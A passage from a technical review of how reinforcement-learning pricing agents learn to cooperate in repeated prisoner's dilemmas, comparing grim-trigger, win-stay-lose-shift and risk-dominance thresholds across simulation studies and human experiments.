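| 48 | 0.75 | 47 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 56 | 0 | 7 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 64 | 0 | 10 |

Grim trigger, the strategy the condition is based on, is absent, partly because of how Kasberger and colleagues define it. They count an agent as playing grim trigger only if its pair settled on mutual cooperation. If an agent's table prescribes the same four actions but its pair ended up defecting, they count it as always defect, because it will never cooperate again. Such agents are fairly common, so training does produce grim-trigger tables, but hardly any pairs keep cooperating with them.

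By contrast, variants of grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for 83 to 95 percent of people's play in the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40. These percentages come from a statistical method that estimates which mix of strategies best fits the observed choices. People did not use either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift.

Two agents that both play win-shift, lose-shift switch between cooperating and defecting together, so they cooperate 50 percent of the time. Cooperation at R = 48 falls from 66 to 60 percent when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 because more agents learn this strategy at the higher δ.

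The cycle is never an equilibrium. When both agents are due to cooperate, one of them could defect and earn 50 instead of R. It would lose nothing later, because the rival would defect in the next period anyway and the cycle would continue on schedule. An agent that follows the cycle instead forgoes 10 points every two periods at R = 40, but only 2 at R = 48.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how agents can make this mistake. Suppose both agents defect in every situation. If an agent's estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls below its estimate for cooperating, it tries cooperating. If its rival happens to switch at about the same time, both earn R, which reinforces the switch. Defecting would earn the agent 50, but it would lead to a situation the agent has rarely been in lately, where it defected and its rival cooperated. Its estimate for that situation may date from when both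 always defected, and so be too low. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, an error of just over 2 points is enough to keep the agent cooperating, although the estimates are in the hundreds.

### More exploration, faster learning and longer memory

An agent that explores more should correct such errors, so its behaviour might move closer to what the theory allows. Kasberger and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one version, exploration decays so slowly that an agent randomly tries each action in each situation about 1,000 times instead of 20. In the other, the exploration rate never falls below 5 percent during training. The table shows cooperation rates for the seven games in which the baseline agents cooperated at least 3 percent of the time. The last column combines 1,000 random tries with a memory of two periods.

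| R | δ | Baseline | 1,000 random tries | Exploration at least 5% | 1,000 tries, two-period memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 37.8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 39.1 | 19.5 | 3.3 | 16.8 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55.4 | 84.7 | 74.1 | 96.6 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 15.6 | 2.9 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 66.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 99.8 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 100.0 |

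More exploration raises cooperation in the three games where cooperating is most valuable and lowers it in the other four. Agents with 1,000 random tries and one-period memory cooperate slightly more than people in the two games with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40, but people still cooperate more in the other games. More exploration also separates games with and without cooperation more sharply, but the dividing line does not move towards the grim-trigger threshold. When exploration never falls below 5 percent, six of the eleven games that satisfy the condition have cooperation rates below 3 percent, compared with four in the baseline.

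The agents' strategies account for part of this pattern. Across the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, win-stay, lose-shift becomes more common as exploration increases, and it is the most common strategy from 100 random tries onwards. Win-shift, lose-shift eventually declines. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one period, so it deters defection only if δ(R − P) is at least T − R. At R = 32, a defector gains 18 points and then loses less than 7 to the punishment, so no discount factor is high enough to deter defection.

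This helps to explain why 92 percent of agents with 1,000 random tries always defect at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium with these payoffs, but Kasberger and colleagues take it to be one and so find the result puzzling. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift also predicts too much cooperation. At R = 40 the strategy is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.67, yet agents that explore more never cooperate at δ = 0.75.

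The learning rate α has no consistent effect on cooperation. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, baseline agents with α = 0.15 cooperate 39 percent of the time. Cooperation drops to about 16 percent when α is 0.05 and to about 20 percent when it is 0.25. Averaged over all games and exploration settings, raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 increases the cooperation rate by about 2 percentage points for agents with one-period memory, but lowers it by about 2 points when agents with longer memories are included. In the four games with high δ and R, however, about 70 percent of the slowest learners (α = 0.05) always defect, compared with around 20 percent of agents with higher learning rates.

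Longer memory also has mixed effects. With baseline exploration, the cooperation rate at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 falls from 60 percent with one period of memory to 49 percent with two and 46 percent with three. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, it rises from 39 to 42 percent and then falls to 21 percent. With 1,000 random tries, two-period memory brings cooperation close to 100 percent in the three easiest games and almost eliminates it at R = 48 and δ = 0.75. Agents with longer memories have more situations to explore, so the researchers let them explore for longer to keep the number of tries per action the same. In the baseline, extra memory does not lead agents to grim trigger either, as its estimated share never exceeds 0.1 percent.

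### Changing partners during training

Kasberger and colleagues also trained agents under conditions closer to laboratory experiments, with stranger matching in groups of ten and repeated games that ended at random. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent in every game except the two with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. The strategies win-stay, lose-shift and win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation used grim trigger.

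The researchers also ran a version in which the games restarted in the same way but each agent kept its partner. Cooperation rates were similar to the baseline, and win-shift, lose-shift and win-stay, lose-shift again accounted for most of the cooperation. Restarting the game therefore does not explain the change, but meeting several partners probably does. One plausible reason is that the win-shift, lose-shift cycle begins when two agents happen to switch at about the same time, which is much less likely with nine possible partners. However, Kasberger and colleagues point out that groups of ten also train for longer, because all ten agents have to settle on a strategy.

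The grim-trigger condition predicts cooperation less well in these groups than in fixed pairs, even though the agents that cooperate now mostly use grim trigger. Cooperation rates are below 10 percent in nine of the eleven games that satisfy the condition. These rates may be more relevant than the baseline rates for a seller whose program meets many different rivals while it learns.

### A learner trained against people

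In another experiment, a program learned by playing against imitations of people. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, recruited 1,847 people online to play a game with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0. For these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold for δ is 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.583. Participants played ten repeated games at a δ of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. All three values met the grim-trigger condition, but grim trigger was risk-dominant only at 0.85.

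Some participants played against other people. Some played against an imitator, a program that copied the choices a randomly drawn participant had made in similar situations. The rest faced an optimiser, which used a variant of Q-learning to maximise its own payoff against the imitator. It could condition its choice on the first round of a game as well as on the previous one. The researchers told participants which kind of opponent they faced. Leaving out the first three games, people cooperated in the first round at the following rates, in percent:

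| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 53 | 77 |
| Imitator | 26 | 30 | 65 |
| Optimiser | 10 | 8 | 57 |

The optimiser never cooperated in the first round at the two lower values of δ and always did at 0.85. The researchers describe this as complete agreement with the risk-dominance threshold, and report that two optimisers playing each other also follow it almost perfectly. But with only three values of δ, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well. The result counts against using the grim-trigger condition as a prediction, since the optimiser opened by defecting in two games that satisfy it. It had learned a good reply to a particular population of people, about half of whom opened by cooperating at δ = 0.55, and defecting against that population earned a higher payoff.

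Risk dominance also predicted people's own behaviour best when they faced the optimiser. If the threshold were a perfect predictor, first-round cooperation would be the same at δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.55, which are both below it, and would jump by 100 percentage points above it. When people played each other, cooperation rose by 12 points between the two lower values and by 29 points across the threshold. Against the optimiser, it fell by 2 points and then rose by 48. The prediction probably improved in large part because people adapted to a program that behaves as the threshold predicts. In the first game, more than half of the participants opened by cooperating, regardless of opponent. By the tenth, hardly anyone did so against the optimiser at the two lower values of δ.

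People's attitude to machines also affected cooperation. The imitator played much as people do, yet participants cooperated with it less than with another person at every δ. At δ = 0.85 they also cooperated less with the optimiser than with people, although it always opened by cooperating, and many took advantage of it. Blonski and colleagues report that participants earned an average of 87 points a round in these games, while the optimiser earned 56.

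## Why learning agents rarely settle on grim trigger

When two agents remember only the last period and use the same strategy, only three of the 16 possible strategies can be an equilibrium: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift. Usui and Ueda proved this in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* by checking every strategy. The agents in their model take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current strategy, and stop when neither has a reason to change. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, report that no pair of different strategies is an equilibrium, provided the agents seldom explore.

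A strategy qualifies only if it is the best reply to itself after each of the four possible outcomes of the last period, because a Q-table has a preferred action in every row. Tit-for-tat fails this test. If two sellers play tit-for-tat at the high price and one undercuts by mistake, each then copies the other's last price, so they take turns undercutting, each earning 1 in one period and 0 in the next. A seller whose turn it is to undercut could keep its price high instead, and both would then earn 0.8 in every period. In the example market, this is more profitable whenever δ is above 0.25. The best reply to tit-for-tat is then to always keep the price high, and the best reply to a seller that does so is to undercut it every period.

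Some of the agents that Kasberger and colleagues trained still learned tit-for-tat. Once exploration stops, two such agents charging the high price never reach the states where tit-for-tat prescribes the wrong action, so they never learn to act differently there.

### The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift

Suppose both sellers play win-stay, lose-shift and priced high last period. A seller that undercuts earns T now and P in the next period, when both price low, and then both return to the high price. A seller that doesn't undercut earns R in both periods. The two paths are identical from the third period on, so undercutting does not pay if

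R + δR ≥ T + δP, which gives δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

The same comparison applies after both sellers have priced low, because the rival is about to price high again. After only one seller has priced low, the rival is about to price low, and pricing low too is better at any δ because it earns P instead of S and brings back the high price one period sooner. The inequality is therefore the only condition.

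In the example market, the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, compared with 0.22 for grim trigger. The numerator is the same as in the grim-trigger condition, but the denominator is R − P instead of the larger T − P, so win-stay, lose-shift always requires more patience. Its threshold can also exceed 1, which the grim-trigger threshold never does. This happens when R is less than halfway from P to T. In the games of Kasberger and colleagues, where T is 50 and P is 25, the halfway point is 37.5:

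| R | Grim-trigger threshold | Win-stay, lose-shift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 2.57 (never met) |

Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium in seven of their twelve games.

### What random moves do to each strategy

At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, each agent picks its less preferred price in 5 percent of periods. If both agents play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift, they always prefer the same action as each other. The chances of each outcome therefore depend only on which action that is:

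| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer to cooperate | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Both prefer to defect | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

The chance that neither agent departs at random is 0.95², or 90.25 percent, and the chance that both do is 0.05², or 0.25 percent.

Two grim-trigger agents prefer to cooperate only if both cooperated last period. Their cooperation breaks down with a probability of 9.75 percent per period, so it lasts about ten periods on average. It resumes only when both agents happen to pick the high price at random in the same period, which takes 400 periods on average. If x is the long-run share of periods in which both cooperate, then

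x = 0.9025x + 0.0025(1 − x), so x = 0.025.

Win-stay, lose-shift differs from grim trigger only in cooperating after mutual defection, which lets the agents return to cooperation within two periods of a mistake unless another random move intervenes. Exactly one agent cooperates in 9.5 percent of periods, whatever happened before, and the strategy calls for both to cooperate after the other 90.5 percent. Allowing for random moves, the share of periods in which both cooperate is 0.905 × 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.0025, or about 0.82.

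The same method gives the long-run results for the other strategies. The last column shows each seller's average profit per period in the example market.

| Strategy of both agents | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.14 |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88% | 0.16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.48 |
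| Win-shift, lose-shift | 43% | 9.5% | 47.5% | 0.44 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.71 |

Two grim-trigger agents that keep exploring thus behave almost like two agents that always defect. Exploring less does not help them in the long run, because they both cooperate in only ε/4 of periods, a share that falls with ε. At ε = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 100 periods, but restarting it takes 40,000. If exploration fades out gradually, a pair with grim-trigger tables will probably be charging the low price when exploration ends, and will keep charging it. This fits the finding of Kasberger and colleagues that such tables were fairly common but hardly any pairs that had them kept cooperating.

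### Too few chances to learn

An agent learns what undercutting is worth only by undercutting from the high price. At ε = 0.1, an agent in a win-stay, lose-shift pair does this about once every 24 periods (5 percent of the 81.7 percent of periods that follow mutual cooperation), while one in a grim-trigger pair does it about once every 800. The grim-trigger agent's estimate of what undercutting is worth, the most important quantity in the grim-trigger condition, therefore changes very slowly.

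Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learning agent against an opponent with a fixed grim-trigger strategy. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, which put the grim-trigger threshold at 0.4. At δ = 0.2, below the threshold, the agent should have learned to always defect, but it learned grim trigger instead. After the agent's first defection, the opponent never cooperated again, so the agent had only one chance to update its estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.2 and starting values of zero, one update raises that estimate to only 1.2, when the true value is 6.25. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent choose the wrong action 1 percent of the time, cooperation could restart, and the agent learned to defect as the theory predicts.

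The agent's error in this experiment favoured grim trigger but did not produce lasting cooperation, because the opponent was already defecting. In general, a permanent punishment deters a player who can calculate in advance how much they would lose, but a trial-and-error learner gets very little experience from which to estimate that loss.

### When patience works against grim trigger

Exploration also changes the thresholds themselves. Barfuss and Meylahn derived the new ones for agents that use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that allows for the agent's own future exploration when it values the next situation. With e = ε/2 for the chance of picking the less preferred action, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift in the payoffs used here is

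δ > [(1−e)(T−R) + e(P−S)] / [(1−2e)²(R−P)].

Without exploration, this reduces to (T−R)/(R−P). At ε = 0.1, the threshold in the example market rises from 0.29 to 0.34. The payoff S now matters because a seller that prices high will sometimes face a rival that has picked the low price at random.

For grim trigger, the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.25, but Barfuss and Meylahn find that there is now also an upper limit, 0.83 in the example. Above it, a seller is too patient to keep punishing. Suppose cooperation has broken down and both sellers prefer the low price. A seller that tries the high price gives up 0.1 if its rival prices low and 0.2 if its rival happens to price high, or 0.105 on average. In return, it has a 5 percent chance of restarting cooperation. At δ = 0.95, a restart is worth about 4.1 in discounted profit, so that chance is worth 0.21, twice what the attempt costs. The best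 reply to a grim-trigger rival is then to keep trying the high price, so grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium.

The original condition has no upper limit on δ, because without random moves a grim-trigger rival would never return to the high price. Ordinary Q-learning gives similar figures, with grim trigger an equilibrium for δ between about 0.25 and 0.80, and win-stay, lose-shift for any δ above about 0.35. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore the only cooperative equilibrium in the example market with this much exploration and a discount factor of 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues made standard.

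### A proof that Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift

Agents that start by defecting may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists. But in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Both players in their model choose actions from a single shared Q-table, and in the simplest version they do not explore.

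The example market shows how the proof works. Let δ be 0.95 and the learning rate 0.15, and suppose both players defected last period. The shared table starts with these values, and its other two rows never come into play:

| Last period | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 10 | 11 |
| Both defected | 5 | 6 |

1. **From always defect to win-shift, lose-shift.** Both players defect, and each update moves the 6 towards 2, the value of earning P forever. After 39 periods it has fallen below 5, so the players now prefer to cooperate after mutual defection.
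2. **From win-shift, lose-shift to win-stay, lose-shift.** The players alternate between cooperating and defecting together. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, they earn only 0.1, and the estimate for doing so falls, from 11 to 10.2 and then to 9.6. It is now below 10, so the players prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.
3. **Staying there.** Both players cooperate in every later period. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 10 towards 16, the value of earning R forever, and the players never switch back.

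The starting values have to be optimistic, meaning that cooperating looks better than a history of mutual defection would justify. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start above P/(1−δ), which is 2 here. If it started at 1.5, the players would defect forever. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above (P+δR)/(1−δ²), or about 8.8, which is the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection. If it started at 7, the players would never stop alternating. The proof also sets upper limits of 8.8 for the first estimate and 16 for the second.

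This route requires optimistic initial values, but agents that explore can learn to cooperate without them. Kasberger and colleagues set their baseline agents' initial values to about 6/(1−δ). At δ = 0.95 that is 120, well below the 500 that permanent mutual defection was worth, yet many of those agents learned to cooperate.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that explore. A random move shifts an estimate by at most an amount proportional to the learning rate, so random moves are unlikely to upset the sequence if the learning rate and the exploration rate are both small enough. The theorem for this case is weaker because it guarantees only that the players will very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift, and the second produces cooperation only about half the time. In the researchers' simulations, no run reached cooperation when players departed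 from their preferred action 20 percent of the time.

In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the table. After 500 rounds of practice against a random opponent, the network played against itself and moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

### Agents with separate tables

The proof relies heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two players that use the same table always make the same move, so neither undercuts the other. They learn that mutual cooperation (R) is better than mutual defection (P). Neither T nor S appears in the conditions on the starting values, although Bertrand and colleagues assume throughout that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. The players therefore learn a strategy that punishes undercutting without having experienced undercutting or punishment.

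Rival firms' agents have separate tables and may not switch to cooperation at the same time. If one agent starts cooperating after mutual defection a few periods before the other does, it earns S instead of R and may go back to defecting before the other joins it. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis and say their proof currently depends on it.

Simulations suggest that separate agents can nevertheless reach the same strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn started 1,000 pairs of agents from random tables in a game with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. With δ = 0.98, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the agents ended up cooperating almost all the time, mostly by playing win-stay, lose-shift. This took on the order of a million periods, or about two years for sellers that change their prices every minute. *Algorithmic and Human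 Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers in a stylised market also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

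## How exploration and learning rates move the boundary of cooperation

Two agents that never stop exploring will eventually abandon any strategy they have learned, so they may spend little time playing win-stay, lose-shift even where it is an equilibrium. Researchers have looked for the boundary, in practice, between conditions where agents mostly cooperate and conditions where they mostly defect. Schaefer fitted a formula for this boundary to simulations, and Meylahn and Schäfer later derived one from the Q-values.

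### A boundary fitted to simulations

Schaefer took the shape of the boundary from evolutionary game theory. In the model, a share p of a large population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. Players meet at random, and the strategy that earns more spreads. Grim trigger takes over if p starts above a critical share, and defection does if p starts below it. This critical share equals p*, the probability of its rival playing grim trigger above which a player does better by playing grim trigger too.

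A potential function turns this process into a landscape, with a hilltop at p* and valleys at p = 0 and p = 1. The population moves downhill like a ball. Schaefer divides the height of the hilltop above the cooperative valley by its height above the defecting valley and, borrowing from physics, treats the result as a ratio of kinetic energies. With grim-trigger payoffs, the ratio works out as

energy ratio = (1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)].

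The valleys are equally deep when p* is one half, which gives a ratio of 1. In the example market at δ = 0.5, p* is one sixth and the ratio is about 80. Since the ratio depends only on p*, it ranks games in the same order as p* does. Schaefer's real addition is the value that the ratio has to reach before cooperation appears:

critical value = δ/(1−δ) · K(α) · ε.

Doubling the exploration rate doubles the critical value. Schaefer estimated the correction factor K(α) from the simulations, separately for each learning rate, and gives no derivation for it. It rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to 333 at α = 0.05 and 1,430 at α = 0.1. According to this formula, fast learners need much better conditions to cooperate than slow ones. Schaefer describes the approach as exploratory and leaves the theory to later work.

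The simulations used 100 pairs of agents for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor δ, learning rate α and exploration rate ε. Both α and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, and δ from 0.525 to 0.975. Each pair played for a million periods at a constant exploration rate, and Schaefer classified the strategies in the final Q-tables. A pair counted as cooperative if its strategies would restore cooperation after mutual defection and would never leave either player exploited more than half the time in the long run. Pairs that always cooperate, or that both play win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift, qualify. Grim-trigger pairs do not, because they never recover from a defection. Schaefer found no comparably clear boundary when unforgiving strategies were included. The formula therefore uses the payoffs of grim trigger to predict cooperation between agents that play other strategies.

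The boundary is sharp only where slack exceeds 0.35, about half of its maximum. Nearer to the grim-trigger condition, cooperation rises gradually, and some slow learners cooperate a great deal before the formula predicts they will. Schaefer used only games with slack above 0.35 to estimate K(α).

In the example market with α = ε = 0.1, the energy ratio reaches its critical value at δ ≈ 0.55. Slack at that point is only a third of its maximum, so the formula locates the start of a gradual rise. For these payoffs, the sharp region begins at δ = 0.72. Reducing α to 0.05 lowers the formula's boundary to about 0.43, below any discount factor that Schaefer simulated.

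Schaefer applied the formula to people by assuming that they make no random moves and setting K(α)·ε to 1. The resulting predictions differed from those of risk dominance in only one of 24 laboratory treatments. Fewer than half of the people in that treatment cooperated, as the energy ratio predicts, but one case is not enough to show which measure is better.

### A boundary derived from Q-values

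Meylahn and Schäfer also keep exploration constant, but they study how much time agents spend in each of the 256 possible pairs of strategies. They prove that if the learning rate is low enough, the agents never stay forever in one pair and keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy, though not necessarily to the other one in the pair. In the example market with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the proof covers only learning rates below about one in a million. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair eventually settles at a value that does not depend on the starting tables.

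These shares depend on how hard each equilibrium is to leave. An agent changes strategy when the two entries in one row of its Q-table swap order, which is most likely in the row where they are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the smallest gap within a row when both agents play win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap when both always defect.

Without exploration, both gaps are easy to calculate. Against a rival that always defects, charging the high price once costs P − S, or 0.1 in the example, whatever happened last period. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is in the rows where the strategy calls for cooperation. An agent that defects there gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next period, so the gap is

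δ(R − P) − (T − R).

At δ = 0.5 this is 0.15, so win-stay, lose-shift is the harder of the two to dislodge. The gaps are equal when

δ = (T − R + P − S)/(R − P),

which is 0.43 in the example. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium as soon as its gap is positive, at δ = 0.29, but it is more stable than always defect only once the gap exceeds P − S. The payoff from cooperating alone therefore matters here, as it does for risk dominance, and the two thresholds have the same numerator.

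Exploration shrinks the gap under win-stay, lose-shift because random moves make its punishments and its returns to cooperation less reliable. It has little effect on the gap under always defect. At δ = 0.5, the smallest gaps in the example market are as follows:

| Exploration rate ε | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.022 |

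Setting the two gaps equal gives the general threshold,

δc = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

The example market now has three thresholds at each exploration rate:

| Lowest δ at which | ε near 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is an equilibrium | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than always defect | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

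Two agents with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 easily satisfy the grim-trigger condition, and both playing win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium. Yet the formula predicts that they will mostly defect. Once ε exceeds about 0.31, no discount factor makes win-stay, lose-shift more stable than defection, although it can remain an equilibrium until ε reaches about 0.45.

Grim trigger cannot be more stable than always defect by this measure. After a defection, both strategies set the low price, and trying the high price instead loses the same profit in that period. But under grim trigger the attempt might restart cooperation, so the gap is no larger than under always defect.

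### How well the derived boundary predicts

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of settings. They used learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, and 380 combinations of R and P, including those of the example market. For each combination of settings, they ran ten simulations of 200 million periods each, from different starting tables.

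They scored the predictions with macro F1. For cooperation and defection separately, this measure combines how often a rule is right when it predicts that outcome with the share of actual cases it identifies, then averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts defection scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and shifting the boundary in either direction made the predictions worse. Accuracy fell somewhat as δ rose.

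These scores come from comparing the time agents spend in five strategy pairs, in each of which both agents play the same strategy. Three strategies count as cooperative: always cooperate; win-stay, lose-shift; and win-shift, lose-shift. The other two, always defect and grim trigger, do not. Win-shift, lose-shift here means cooperating only after both players defected, which Meylahn and Schäfer call anti-grim trigger. The five pairs account for 77 to 90 percent of the agents' time, depending on the learning and exploration rates. Grim trigger is practically absent at every setting.

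The formula predicts mutual cooperation less well than mutual defection. Its score is about 0.95 for whether both agents defect in at least half of all periods, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both cooperate in at least half. Just on the cooperative side of the boundary, only one agent cooperates in many periods, and each is exploited about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks the point where defection stops dominating. In a market, it would indicate when prices are no longer mostly competitive, but it would be a poor guide to when both sellers keep their prices high.

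### Why the learning rate still matters

The learning rate α does not appear in the formula for δc because the formula compares the true long-run values of the actions, which depend on the payoffs, δ and how often the agents explore. The learning rate affects only how quickly the agents' estimates approach these values and how much they fluctuate around them.

The learning rate α does affect how long the agents take to settle into their long-run shares of time in each equilibrium. An agent needs a run of unusual payoffs to swap the order of two entries in its table. If α is low, each payoff moves an estimate only slightly, so the run has to be long. If ε is also low, unusual payoffs are rare. The agents may then stay in the first equilibrium they reach for the whole simulation, and their starting tables influence which equilibrium they reach first.

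Meylahn and Schäfer tested for this by starting agents from ten different sets of Q-values. They considered a setting settled if, after 200 million periods, the share of time spent in each of the five main strategy pairs differed by less than 5 percentage points between starts. The minimum exploration rate for settling was roughly proportional to δ/α, so agents that learn half as fast have to explore about twice as much. For this reason, they restricted their main tests to α and ε of at least 0.1. The score fell to 0.85 when both rates were 0.05 and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. For sellers that reprice every minute, 200 million periods is about 380 years, so real agents with low rates would probably never reach the long-run shares.

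The same problem may explain why Schaefer's boundary depends on α while the derived one does not. Schaefer's learning and exploration rates were at most 0.1 and the runs were 200 times shorter, so most agents had probably not settled. In the main simulations, every agent started with estimates based on permanent cooperation. Slow learners take longer to revise these estimates, so K(α) may partly reflect how much of their initial optimism remained after a million periods. Pessimistic starting values did lead to less cooperation in Schaefer's simulations. At α = ε = 0.1, the one setting both studies cover, the boundaries almost coincide in the example market, at 0.55 and 0.54.

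Unsettled agents could also account for a disagreement about grim trigger. Schaefer found a noticeable share of grim-trigger pairs among the non-cooperative outcomes, even in games with a lot of slack.

### Noise that helps agents reach cooperation

Random fluctuations can also help agents find a cooperative equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn showed this by comparing three versions of learning that differ in how much the agents know and how much they adjust at each step.

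In the first version, each agent switches immediately to the best reply to its rival's current strategy. At most 4 of the 256 possible starting pairs lead to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs. In the second version, the agents still know the correct average payoffs but adjust their Q-values gradually. Up to 40 or 50 percent of random starting Q-tables lead to win-stay, lose-shift, as long as α and ε are below about 0.1. In the third version, the agents estimate the average payoffs from batches of a few thousand periods, which introduces sampling error. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, more than 80 percent of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift. All the simulations with gradual learning used δ = 0.99.

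In the third version, the shares of pairs playing always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges agents from the first two strategies more easily, an idea that Meylahn and Schäfer later turned into a formula.

The formula only partly fits these results. At ε = 0.1, it gives thresholds of 0.90 and 0.63 for the two games that Barfuss and Meylahn studied, both below their δ of 0.99. At ε = 0.3, both thresholds exceed 1, so defection should dominate at any δ, and cooperation was low. But one threshold also exceeds 1 at ε = 0.2, where Barfuss and Meylahn report high cooperation for suitable batch sizes. Their agents use Expected SARSA and update only after a whole batch, so a formula for ordinary Q-learning may not apply exactly.

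Agents that explored too little (ε = 0.03) took longer to learn. Barfuss and Meylahn think that an early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learning agents because it allowed too few rounds and too little exploration.

### Exploration that fades out

In the studies discussed so far in this section, agents never stop exploring. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies agents whose exploration fades out, in a two-price version of the market of Calvano and colleagues. In this version, R is 0.88 and P is 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale. δ is 0.95, α is 0.15, and ε falls as e^(−0.0001t).

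At first the agents act almost entirely at random, so neither can gain by rewarding or punishing the other, and always defecting is the only equilibrium. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium when the exploration rate ε falls below 0.515, after 6,633 periods. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes one when ε falls below 0.292, after 12,308 periods. The simulated agents followed this timetable closely, with hardly any pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift before it became an equilibrium. In the end, 41 percent of pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, 3.6 percent always defected and 2.4 percent played grim trigger. The remaining 53 percent settled on pairs of strategies that are not equilibria.

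The agents have only a limited time to learn win-stay, lose-shift. If both are defecting, they can discover the value of mutual cooperation only by choosing the high price at random in the same period. The chance of this is 2.1 percent per period when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, and it falls to 0.008 percent by period 40,000. The agents also have to start preferring cooperation at about the same time.

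A faster decay shortens this time, as den Boer and colleagues found when they varied β in ε = e^(−βt):

| β | Period in which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Pairs that end in win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

Skipping the early phase did not help much. When exploration started at 0.292 and decayed from there, only about 36 percent of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and learning was still slow.

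Exploration seems to have opposite effects in different studies. Cooperation is more common when exploration decays more slowly, which means more exploration in total, but rarer when agents explore at a higher constant rate. The difference is in the timing. Agents whose exploration fades need enough of it early on to find a cooperative strategy, which they can then keep because exploratory moves stop disrupting it. Agents that explore at a constant rate need a strategy that can withstand those disruptions indefinitely.

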